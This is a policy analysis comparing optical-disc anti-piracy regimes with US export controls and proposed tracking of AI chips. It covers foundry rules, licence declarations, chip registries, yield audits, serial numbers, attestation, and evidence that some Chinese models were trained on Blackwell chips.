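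BIS said the change gives the government "critical oversight" over companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. It is presumably concerned about shell companies set up in places with few restrictions to order chips for Chinese owners. A transistor count does not protect against a shell company that orders many modest chips or misleads the packaging firm about what else will go into the product.

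### Objections from designers and packaging firms

Designers outside the favoured countries have the most to lose. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points to Israel, which has a substantial chip-design industry. Israeli companies cannot be authorised, so those that make advanced chips and are not already approved face immediate disruption. They had little warning, because BIS released the rule on 16 November, three days before it took effect. The 31 December deadline does not help them, because it concerns a status they cannot have.

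In 2025 BIS defended its choice of countries by saying that they belong to multilateral export-control arrangements, have the authority to control sensitive items, or have some other incentive to comply. It argued that companies there are less likely to misstate what their chips can do. BIS included Taiwan but not Israel, though neither belongs to the main arrangement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It may have included Taiwan simply because leaving it out would have stopped much of the industry. BIS had noted that the chosen places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

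Packaging firms have a related complaint. Lee (2026), in *US closes "fast track" for AI chips routed through Southeast Asia*, a report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, describes the approved-packager route as a quick way for chip companies to handle orders from designers in third countries. The US has narrowed that route, raising fears for Samsung's foundry business and for Korean packaging firms. Several of those firms had been on BIS's approved list since January 2025, and being on it is now worth less to them. They could reasonably expect a government that had vetted them to keep accepting their word. Lee reports that the US wants to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through paper companies elsewhere. An honest packaging firm can't do much about that, because it sees the chips but not who owns the companies ordering them.

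Foundries have to do more paperwork, but they have less reason to complain. BIS presented the 2025 rule as a response to companies that had asked for clearer guidance on how to check a chip. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, while many design and package them.

Companies can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, when it will have been in force for two months. Morrison Foerster notes that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on a broad range of industries. US law lets BIS issue export rules without consulting first, which makes sense when advance notice would set off a rush of shipments, but that is a weaker justification for the treatment of designers in friendly countries.

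### A production licence or a customer list

The foundry rule can be called a production licence because of its effect. Chips from an unlisted designer cannot leave the plant without the government's permission, and a foundry will not start a run that it may be unable to deliver. For a Chinese-owned designer, the result is much the same as a ban on having its chips made. The rule also requires customer checks, as disc law did. The Philippine plant that reported a doubtful order gained protection by doing so, as does a foundry that reports on an authorised designer.

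However, the rule does not require a foundry to hold a licence to operate, so there is no licensed address and no licence that expires after three years. TSMC can build a plant, buy machines and print wafers without asking BIS, and the rule applies only when a chip is about to move. It also gives BIS officers no right to enter a foundry in Taiwan unannounced. The approved packaging firms come closest to the licensed disc plants, since BIS vets them by name, can visit before approving them and can remove them from the list. But unlike an unlicensed disc plant that pressed discs, an unlisted packaging firm commits no offence by packaging a chip.

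Disc laws applied primarily to domestic plants, but the rule, like other export controls, does not cover ordinary sales inside the United States. A foundry in Arizona can therefore generally deliver to an American designer without triggering the presumption.

This is better described as a list of trusted customers, with everyone else treated as suspect by default. Such a list helps against orders like Sophgo's, but not against smuggled Nvidia chips.

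The most important difference is whose law applies. The United States pressed other governments to license disc plants, but those governments then passed their own laws and sent their own inspectors. Under the foundry rule, the United States claims authority over factories abroad because they use American technology. The rule works on TSMC because TSMC needs that technology and its American customers, but it has much less force with a Chinese foundry that is already cut off from both. Taiwan could license advanced foundries itself and inspect them under its own law, which would be a production licence like the one Malaysia required for disc plants.

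## Declaring what is made and held

A declaration is a legally required report to an authority about what someone has made, held, sold or used. An output declaration covers what a factory produced over some period, a stock declaration covers what a company holds on a particular day, and a transfer declaration covers each sale or handover and names both parties. An official with all three can check them against one another, because closing stock should equal opening stock plus whatever the company made or bought, minus whatever it sold or scrapped. A dealer who began the month with 1,000 chips, bought 500, sold 300 and scrapped 10 should have 1,190 left. If an inspector counts only 1,100, the dealer has to explain what happened to the other 90.

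A dealer could hide a sale by omitting it and understating purchases by the same amount, and the books would still balance. The supplier's delivery records would expose this. Declarations are therefore much more useful when someone else, with no reason to join in the lie, has recorded the same event.

### How inspectors could check a disc plant

Nigeria's regulations require a registered disc plant to record its dealings in equipment, as in the Philippines, and also every transaction in raw materials. For each order, the plant must record the quantity supplied, the delivery address and how the customer paid, and keep the shipping papers and invoices. If an agent placed the order, the plant must find out who the actual customer was and where that customer is.

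Inspectors can compare these records with evidence outside the plant's files. They can check whether the raw material used matches the number of discs made, whether the equipment records match the machines on the premises, and whether the plant's imports and exports match customs records.

Suppose a disc takes 16 grams of polycarbonate and a plant normally wastes 5% of its material. Ten tonnes should then produce about 594,000 discs. If the order book shows only 450,000, around 144,000 discs are unexplained. To blame the gap on waste, the plant would have to claim it threw away 28% of its plastic, and an inspector could ask to see the scrap. The plant could still buy polycarbonate off the books, but Nigeria also requires approval to import or export certain raw materials, so the purchase might turn up in customs files.

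California law requires commercial disc manufacturers to keep a current inventory of their equipment and a record of every equipment transaction, including the make, model and serial number. They must let law enforcement officers inspect these records, and must keep a sample of each title and the customer's name and address for at least five years. Because inspectors can read serial numbers off the machines, a plant that owns four presses and declares three can't easily pass off the fourth as one of the others.

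### What foundries report

Foundries began filing declarations of output in 2025, under the same rule that created the lists of approved and authorised designers. Every quarter, a foundry must tell BIS which advanced chips it sold for each authorised designer, giving the product names, the quantity and, if known, the model number. The report also includes the designer's contact details and the foundry's completed questionnaire about the designer. Reports are due a month after the quarter ends, so BIS may not hear about a chip sold at the start of February until the end of May.

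These reports resemble a disc plant's production figures, but they leave out most of the AI chips that matter, because a foundry does not have to report chips it makes for approved designers such as Nvidia. In one passage explaining the rule, BIS suggests that foundries report on approved designers too, but the reporting section covers only authorised ones. When an authorised designer gains approval, its chips drop out of the reports, so the declared total could fall while production rises.

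The reports help BIS learn about newer and less familiar customers, as it intended. An order for 200,000 large processors from an unknown designer in Taipei would stand out. But the reports don't help in working out how many AI chips exist. BIS can still require reports from approved designers and packaging firms that raise security concerns, but doing so with Nvidia would be a large step.

The quarterly reporting duty also applies only to foundries, so BIS cannot check a foundry's figure against another company's. A packaging firm knows how many finished chips it made from a foundry's wafers. If it reported that number, BIS could look for discrepancies, much as a Nigerian inspector can compare quantities of plastic and discs.

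### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for many more declarations when it eased its policy on sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS reviews applications for these chips case by case if the exporter makes the required certifications. Otherwise, it applies a presumption of denial.

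An exporter must first declare how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. Its sales of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of that number. If Nvidia had shipped a million units in the US, it could export up to 500,000. The count runs from the chip's first commercial sale in the US to the date of the application, so a chip that sold well for two years has a high limit even if US demand has since fallen.

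In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the cap in terms of the amount of product shipped, but the regulation itself uses the sum of total processing performance (TPP). The two measures give the same result for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP, but they could differ if BIS counted several models together.

BIS has no record of ordinary US sales, so the cap depends on a number that only the seller has. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It could presumably ask Nvidia's large customers for their purchase records, but the rule does not require those customers to report anything.

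Some of the other certifications would be hard to check even with full access to the company's books. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for users in the United States. An auditor cannot look up what a foundry would have made if China had ordered nothing.

The exporter must list any customers in China, Russia, Iran or five other places who will use the chips over a network, including foreign branches of companies based there. It must also submit the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers and describe the physical security at the site. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample that it chooses. Nigerian inspectors can similarly take four discs from each mould. The laboratory's test can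 show that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, but not how many there are.

### What the licence records revealed

On 19 November 2026 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures from these licence applications, which are normally confidential. Under US export law, the Commerce Department must give such information to the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee on request, as Rep. Meeks's office explained when Democrats asked for information themselves.

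Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that the approvals included 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, and that the records still listed the approved orders as "not shipped". Nvidia said it had stopped sending licensed chips of that generation to China. If the companies had shipped every approved chip, and the 50% cap applied to all of them, they would have needed to sell at least 1.76 million units of the same models in the US.

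A licence therefore records what a seller planned and what BIS allowed, which can be very different from what the seller shipped. BIS made a similar point in 2021, after the same committee released records of 301 licences, worth almost $103 billion, for sales to Huawei and SMIC. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* quotes the agency's warning that the approvals alone could not give "meaningful insight into the exports going to these two companies". BIS had an interest in playing the figures down, but it was right about this. Learning what was shipped requires comparing licences with shipping records.

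The 2026 release also casts doubt on the certifications. Every Nvidia and AMD application stated that the risk of diversion was low. Yet many of Nvidia's applications named companies that might install the systems in data centres, including two, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, that may not exist. Dhar writes in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that New York Times reporters found the two firms' offices in China empty and met nobody there who had heard of them. Nvidia also applied in April to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company with ties to Megaspeed, the firm under investigation for possible smuggling. Nvidia's spokesman said that all its shipments were legal and had the government's authorization.

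These doubts arose only when someone visited the address. A licensing officer reading the forms in Washington would have seen a company name, a location and a statement that the risk was low.

### Reports that go to the wrong government

The November 2026 rule introduced a monthly declaration of transfers. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Exporters using this exemption must send BIS a report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, which leaves very little time to report a sale made on the last day.

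The National Law Review's list of required details includes a product code but no serial numbers. BIS will therefore learn that a company received 10,000 chips of a certain model, but if 10,000 chips of that model later turn up elsewhere, the report will not show whether they are the same ones.

The rule also requires a narrow declaration of compute. It exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. To use the exemption, a supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer receives and what checks the supplier has made (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

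All these reports go to BIS, but the chips end up in other countries, whose governments may know much less. Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he has asked Washington for a list of buyers so that Malaysia can keep its own records and watch for re-exports.

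Malaysia lacks this information because it does not require a licence to import AI chips and its rules have not required data centres to name their end users, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports. Since July 2025 exporters have needed a permit to send US-made AI chips out of the country. Investigators can compare those permits with customs manifests, and the minister has said his officials are checking manifests and declarations for re-exported chips. He told reporters he had not yet seen documents proving any such trade, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. But smugglers are unlikely to declare AI chips on a manifest. With import records, inspectors would know which chips should be in a given building.

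The Malaysian government now plans to make data centres declare their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import that fall under US export controls. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, and 55 of them had begun operating. A bill on data centres is due to reach Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval.

Operators may be unable to answer every question, since most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some provide only the building, power and cooling for tenants' own machines, and may know little about who uses those machines. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) argued that the priority should be a secure way to report that lets the authorities identify the facilities concerned without exposing commercial information.

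Electricity use could serve as a check on the declared number of chips, as polycarbonate did for discs, though a much rougher one. Suppose a chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws one kilowatt when busy and half a kilowatt when mostly idle. A site drawing 10 megawatts could contain 10,000 busy chips or 20,000 mostly idle ones. Tom's Hardware, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. It also noted that the minister had not said whether operators would declare models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. Power records should still expose crude lies. An operator that declares 20,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 2,000 has probably sold the rest or never switched them on.

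### A registry of every chip

A chip registry would combine these separate reports into one ledger of every AI chip, its owner and its transfers until it is scrapped. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that inspectors could not enforce rules on large training runs if a developer could stockpile untracked chips. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an international registry meant to make AI development more visible to governments.

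*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, published in 2025, proposes that governments be able to halt training runs above a set size. It combines a global registry with customer checks, a documented chain of custody and verification of each chip's location after sale. It would also track important manufacturing equipment and components, and have auditors review the supply chain afterwards. Sastry and colleagues treat the registry mainly as a source of information, whereas here it supports a ban. The ban needs a far more complete registry, since a government that only wants to follow trends can tolerate some missing chips.

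Reporting could sensibly start with the packaging firm, since it makes the first finished chip. The firm would record the chip's model, its identifying number and the company that took delivery. Each seller would then report the next transfer, and each buyer would confirm it. Server builders would record which machines they installed the chips in, data centres would report where those machines were, and the last owner would report scrapping the chips.

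Auditors could look for transfers that a seller reported but no buyer confirmed, and for chips that a buyer received but failed to account for. They could also check that the number of chips entered in the registry, minus those scrapped, equals the total held by all owners. At a data centre, an inspector could choose machines at random and compare the chips inside with the ledger. If 2% of the chips at a large site were missing, a random check of 100 chips would find at least one missing chip about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Checking every chip would take much longer and often mean shutting down machines that customers were using.

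Chips that companies had already bought would be harder to deal with. Their owners would have to declare their stock once, and anyone who had acquired chips illegally would leave them out. Auditors could compare the declarations with old sales records from Nvidia and the server builders, though these might show only the first few owners.

Sastry and colleagues claim that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on companies' own figures for the compute they use in training, and had no independent technical means of checking them. That criticism seems right for training compute. Chips are easier to verify because a buyer, a seller and perhaps a customs officer have each seen them, but a registry would have to collect their separate records to make use of this.

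The United States briefly had a stock declaration. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and connected by fast networks. That equals about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, or more than 130 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A new order revoked Biden's in January 2025. Ansari concludes that such reporting proved administratively workable, but that nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies had reason to lie.

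### Privacy and the small owner

A complete registry would hold sensitive information. If rivals could see how many chips a company was buying and where it was installing them, they could guess its plans, and a hostile government might use the registry to choose targets. Sastry and colleagues warn of threats to personal privacy, leaks of strategic and commercial information, and too much power in the hands of whoever controls compute. They recommend leaving out small-scale computing and using technology that protects privacy.

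Limiting the registry to large holdings would exempt a university laboratory with 50 chips from reporting. But a smuggler could stay below the limit by splitting orders among front companies. If only owners of 1,000 or more chips had to report, 50 companies could buy 900 each, or 45,000 in total, without filing a report.

Governments could avoid much of this problem by applying the limit only to owners. Makers and sellers would still report every sale, so the authority could notice if 50 new companies in the same city each ordered 900 chips. Small owners would appear in the sellers' reports but would not have to file their own. The authority would still learn the names of small buyers, which some would object to, and it would lose track of a chip if a small owner sold it privately. Disc regulators faced less of this trade-off because they counted factories and machines and did not regulate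 people who bought CDs.

### How a small error hides many chips

A registry is only complete if the first count is right, and that count depends on a figure that outsiders can't easily see. Suppose that a foundry processes 100,000 wafers of one AI chip, and that each wafer has room for 60 chips. That makes 6 million candidates, some of which will have defects. The share that works is the yield. If the yield is 70%, then:

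100,000 wafers × 60 candidates × 0.70 = 4,200,000 working chips

If the real yield is 71%, the foundry has made 4,260,000 chips. An auditor who accepts the declared yield will miss 60,000 of them, although it is wrong by only one percentage point. If the missing chips were as powerful as H100s, there would be nearly 80 times as many as it takes to trigger the November rule, and at their peak rate they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two days.

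The number of wafers is probably the most reliable figure in the calculation. Yield is the least reliable, because it changes as engineers improve the process and companies treat it as a trade secret. A designer can also disable the faulty part of a chip and sell it as a weaker model, so whether a chip counts as working is partly a commercial decision.

Test records would narrow the error most directly. Machines test each chip on a wafer and store the result, so an auditor with those files could count the passes without estimating a yield. If the auditor could only retest a random sample of 1,000 wafers, it would contain 60,000 candidates, and the margin of error would be about:

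1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60,000) ≈ 0.0037

That is 0.37 percentage points, or roughly 22,000 chips across the whole run. The true margin would be wider because defects tend to cluster on the same wafers.

Test files don't help if somebody has falsified them. An employee could mark good chips as faulty and sell them privately, and the recorded yield would look normal. Counting memory stacks provides a check from outside the foundry. If each finished chip needs six stacks, the declared 4.2 million chips would use 25.2 million. If memory makers reported delivering 25.5 million for this product, the extra 300,000 would be enough for 50,000 undeclared chips. This is the same method as weighing a disc plant's polycarbonate, and it should work better in one respect, because nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from three companies.

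Packaging firms could supply a third count. If a firm received 4.2 million working chips and spoiled 2% of them during assembly, it would ship 4,116,000 and have 84,000 spoiled ones. Auditors would need to see the spoiled chips, or watch the firm destroy them, since a firm that exaggerated its losses could keep working chips it had reported as spoiled. They would also have to allow for memory stacks that broke or were still in a warehouse, which might account for 300,000 extra stacks.

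## Marking discs and chips so that they can be traced

An auditor may work out from wafers and memory stacks that 50,000 chips are missing. If customs officers later open a crate of chips, they can tell whether these are among the missing ones only if each chip has a mark that somebody recorded earlier.

A source mark identifies the factory or machine that made an item, and a unit mark, such as a serial number, identifies a single item. Either mark is of little use if someone can copy it onto something else, so an investigator may also need proof of identity, which shows that the mark belongs to the item carrying it, much as a passport's photograph shows that the passport belongs to its holder. Disc regulators relied on source marks and had no unit marks. AI chips can carry both, and some can also provide proof of identity.

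### The two codes on a disc

The SID code consists of two codes, which are put on the disc in different ways. Philips and IFPI ran the scheme and charged nothing for it, according to CDRinfo's *Philips announces program for SID code*.

The mastering code identifies the laser beam recorder that wrote the glass master. It consists of the letters IFPI and a short code beginning with L. The recorder writes the code near the centre of the glass, so it passes to the nickel plates grown from that glass and to every disc pressed from them.

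The mould code consists of the letters IFPI and four or five characters that identify the plant and the mould that shaped the plastic. It sits in the metal of the mould, outside the area that the stamper covers, so it stays in place when workers change the stamper for the next title. Both codes are tiny, but a person can read them by tilting the disc towards a light.

The two codes can identify different companies. Discs pressed in Bulgaria from the Swiss plant's unauthorized masters could have carried a Swiss mastering code and a Bulgarian mould code, and an investigator with such a disc would have known to visit both plants.

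Neither code changes from one disc to the next. A mould that ran all year on a line of average output would put the same code on some 3.5 million discs, regardless of title or customer. An investigator can therefore trace a disc bought at a market stall to a machine, but needs the plant's order book and stored samples to find out who ordered the title. Nothing on the disc identifies the shops and people who bought it. Rights holders could accept this because the offence they most wanted to stop took place at the plant.

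The specification for Super Audio CD, a high-quality music format, made the code compulsory. Plants could leave it off ordinary CDs and DVDs unless a law or a customer required it. More and more countries passed such laws, some owners of recordings refused to use plants without the code, and IRMA, a trade body for disc manufacturers, required source identifiers in its anti-piracy programme. CDRinfo put adoption at more than 80% of the world's CD plants. That figure is a share of plants, not discs, so it doesn't show how much pirate output carried a code. Pirates would naturally prefer plants that had not adopted it.

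### Missing and forged codes

A dishonest plant could use moulds without a code, polish the code off, or scratch it off the finished discs. It could also engrave another plant's code to send investigators to the wrong factory. CDRinfo's *Music industry pushes EU for anti-piracy CD codes* (2002) reports that Frances Moore, then IFPI's regional director for Europe, said that forging a code was difficult but not impossible, and that IFPI could normally spot a fake. She was campaigning for a compulsory code at the time, and IFPI could not count the fakes it had missed.

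Investigators could check the code against marks that the mould left by accident. Machining and wear leave fine scratches in a mould's metal, and the molten plastic copies them onto every disc. IFPI's forensic laboratory compared pirate discs under a microscope with reference discs from known plants, much as a ballistics examiner matches a bullet to a gun. If the code belonged to one plant but the scratches matched discs from another, the code was false.

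This method needs a reference disc from the right mould, so inspectors have good reason to collect discs from each mould, as Nigerian rules allow. A covert plant supplies no reference discs, but the laboratory could still show that discs seized in two cities came from the same mould, and after a raid it could compare them with the moulds on the premises. An old reference disc may no longer match, because a mould's marks change as it wears and a plant can repolish a mould or throw it away.

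In October 2002 music and film companies asked the European Commission to make the SID code compulsory in an anti-piracy law it was drafting. IFPI's trade adviser called the code a very cheap way to fight piracy, and many plants in the EU already used it. A Commission spokesman replied that if a record company or film producer wanted its plants to use the system, "that's up to them", CDRinfo reported.

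This was a reasonable answer for a company's own orders, since the company could require the code in its contracts. But a pirate's client will never insist on a code. The main benefit of making the code compulsory is that a disc without one becomes evidence of an offence, which private contracts can't achieve.

The EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights tells member states to encourage trade associations to recommend a code on optical discs, but does not require one. Its preamble warns against misusing such measures to block parallel imports, which are goods sold lawfully in one country and resold in another without the brand owner's consent. This suggests another reason for caution, since a record company could use the code to find out which plant had pressed a cheap but legal import.

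### Serial numbers on servers

AI hardware has carried serial numbers from the start. Chip makers put them on their products, and server builders give each finished machine its own. The builders keep records by serial number, if only to honour warranties.

In November 2026 Bloomberg's reporters used one of these numbers to trace a server rack listed in Chinese paperwork. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the rack, which holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, as collateral for a bank loan of about $14 million. The reporters entered its serial number in a public warranty database, which led them to the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. Three days after Bloomberg published, Gigabyte said it had traced the numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte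 traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte didn't name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

The serial number identified one sale to one customer, which a SID code cannot do. Gigabyte had no record of what happened after that sale, so the public trail ended there. A chip registry would be meant to fill this gap by recording every later transfer.

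The case also began with documents filed with Chinese regulators, from which the reporters took the number. The documents included it because the lender needed to know which machine it could seize. A borrower could copy or invent a number, though a bank lending $14 million would presumably want to know that the machine existed. A smuggler who never borrows against the equipment leaves no such record. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) adds that serial numbers often help only after a server has been diverted, and that Gigabyte's other safeguards, such as customers' written promises not to divert servers, are largely paperwork.

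A printed number is evidence only if the label has stayed on its machine. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the records in five US prosecutions describe relabelled goods. Even an original label identifies the server, but not necessarily the chips inside it, because technicians replace failed parts. A server that left Taiwan with eight Blackwell chips could still have its original label after someone removed them all.

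### Identifiers that software can read

Nvidia's data-centre chips also report a long string called a UUID (universally unique identifier) to software. An operator with thousands of chips can use it to find the one that is overheating. DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia monitoring tool, reads the temperature, workload, power use and errors of every chip in a server and publishes them, along with each chip's exact model and UUID, on a web page for other programs to collect.

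Lava, an Israeli security firm, searched for such pages that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Four scans between March and May 2026 found more than 2,000 servers, belonging to nearly 300 organisations and containing over 12,000 different chips, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The UUIDs let researchers count each chip once, even if it appeared in all four scans.

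According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Lava reported on 22 October 2026 that 4,724 of the chips it had identified were at internet addresses in China. These included 374 Blackwell chips, of which 32 were B300s, enough to fill four ordinary eight-chip servers. About 86% of the Blackwell chips were in groups of eight, as expected in working servers. Liu linked the B300s to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*.

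Lava warned that the location of an internet address is not definitive, because an operator can route traffic through China from a machine elsewhere. It also said that the finding did not establish a breach of export controls. The total for China is also in doubt. Two weeks earlier, Help Net Security had given it as 1,967, behind the United States with 5,274 and Romania with 2,054. If China had 4,724, those three countries would account for 12,052 chips, leaving almost none of the 12,000 or so for the rest of the world. Lava may have used a different scan or a different way of locating addresses for its later post. The discrepancy affects any estimate of China's share, but not the finding of 32 B300s.

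Nvidia did not dispute the finding. Its spokesperson called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has, and said that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent, as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* and The Vanguard USA report. Court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have discovered, so the true figure could be much higher. Lava's sample can't provide a better estimate, because it includes only operators careless enough to leave a monitoring page open, and those running large smuggled clusters have more reason than most to close theirs.

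Nvidia could probably learn more from the 32 identifiers than Lava could. If it can match each UUID to a chip it made and a sale, it could name the first buyer, as Gigabyte did with its rack. But this kind of evidence may not last, because Lava now urges operators to hide their monitoring pages from the public. Lava had found a flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring tool, which Nvidia has since fixed.

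Whoever controls a server can edit the UUIDs on its web page. Lava's readings are probably genuine, because people in China have no obvious reason to pretend to own banned chips. The same pages would be less reliable for an inspector, because a data centre in Malaysia that had sold 1,000 of its chips could keep publishing their identifiers, with plausible temperatures, for years.

### Keys inside the chip

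Attestation is designed to prevent this kind of deception. The chip signs data with a secret key that the maker stores in it during manufacture, typically by burning the key into tiny, permanent fuses. The maker keeps or publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not forge them. Nvidia has built attestation into its data-centre chips since the H100, mainly so that customers can check that a rented machine is genuine before sending it confidential data.

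The check has four steps.

1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs this number with its secret key, along with a summary of the software controlling it.
3. The inspector's computer checks the signature against the public key, and the public key against the maker's certificate.
4. It compares the software summary with the approved versions and looks up whether the maker has cancelled the certificate.

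The random number prevents an operator from recording an answer and replaying it later. A valid answer therefore proves that a device holding that key was switched on and working when the inspector asked, which a list of UUIDs cannot prove.

Attestation doesn't prove that the device is in the room, because an operator could pass the inspector's question over the internet to the real chip in another country and return its answer. Some proposals for checking a chip's location therefore also time the answer. Attestation also assumes that nobody has extracted the key. Anyone who did could load it into an ordinary computer that answered for a chip that had been sold or never existed. The maker has to be trustworthy too, since it could certify keys for chips that it left out of its declarations.

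Some of these weaknesses matter less if an attack leaves traces. In a survey of hardware proposals, Ansari argues that the standard for checking compliance should be tamper-evident hardware, which shows interference, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors use seals in this way, since a thief can cut the seal on a container but an inspector will see that it is broken. Someone would have to inspect the chips from time to time, because a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one.

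Attestation also depends on the operator's cooperation. A chip won't respond if it has failed, if its owner has unplugged it, or if it is sitting in a smuggler's warehouse. By contrast, an officer can read the SID code or printed serial number on a seized item without switching anything on.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing

Engineers can also identify a chip by accidental differences in its circuits. No factory can make billions of transistors exactly alike, so chips of the same design differ slightly, and some circuits run a little faster than others meant to be identical. Engineers can compare pairs of these circuits and record which is faster in each pair. The results serve as a fingerprint that in principle nobody can copy, because not even the factory can control the variations that produce it.

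This method resembles the microscopic matching of discs more than a stored key does, although a mould leaves its marks on millions of discs and each chip's pattern is unique. It could expose a label or UUID moved from one chip to another. As with disc matching, the main requirement is a reference reading, which someone has to take before the chip leaves the factory. Heat, voltage and age change the readings, so a match is a matter of degree.

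How good the match must be depends on the question. Suppose that two different chips appear to match once in a million comparisons. If an inspector wants to confirm that a chip is the one on its label, a single comparison is enough, and the risk of a false match is one in a million. But if police find an unlabelled chip and compare it with 5 million registered ones, they should expect about five false matches:

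5,000,000 × 0.000001 = 5

The error rate would have to be one in a billion to reduce false matches to one in every 200 searches. A fingerprint that works well for checking a claimed identity may therefore be of little use for discovering an unknown one.

### Reading a model's weights

All these marks help only when an investigator can examine or contact the hardware. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has tried to learn about chips from the AI models produced with them. In November 2026 he published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which covers models with publicly downloadable weights.

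Before training starts, software fills a model's weights with random-looking numbers. A generator produces them from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip divides this work among its many processing units to save time, and the number of units affects where each value lands. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 units, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the same three values land at positions 1, 41 and 81.

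Nvidia's chip families have different numbers of these units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 have 132, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 have 152. Someone who recovers both the seed and the arrangement can therefore work out which family generated the numbers.

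Training overwrites most of the starting values of a model's weights, but some survive. A language model has a row of weights for each symbol it can read, and developers usually reserve some symbols that never appear in the training data. The rows for those symbols can keep their starting values.

DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement. He estimated that the best chance match in a search that large would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest results for six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. All four companies are Chinese, and their earlier models matched Hopper chips. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched their disclosures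 every time.

He then ran the same software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An H100 reproduced the preserved rows of the older DeepSeek-V3, and neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. The match disappeared when he changed the seed by one. These exact matches are much better evidence than a statistical resemblance alone, and they are the part other researchers can most easily repeat.

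AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same arrangement as Blackwell if its operator switches off half or slightly more of its units. DePue could rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some calculations differently. Of the 377 preserved values for which the two makers' chips give different results, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not make this distinction for the other five models, but a laboratory using AMD chips would have had to configure them in an odd way for no obvious benefit.

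The result has had only limited checking. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified it independently, but he did not name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code lacked data for two of the six models. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

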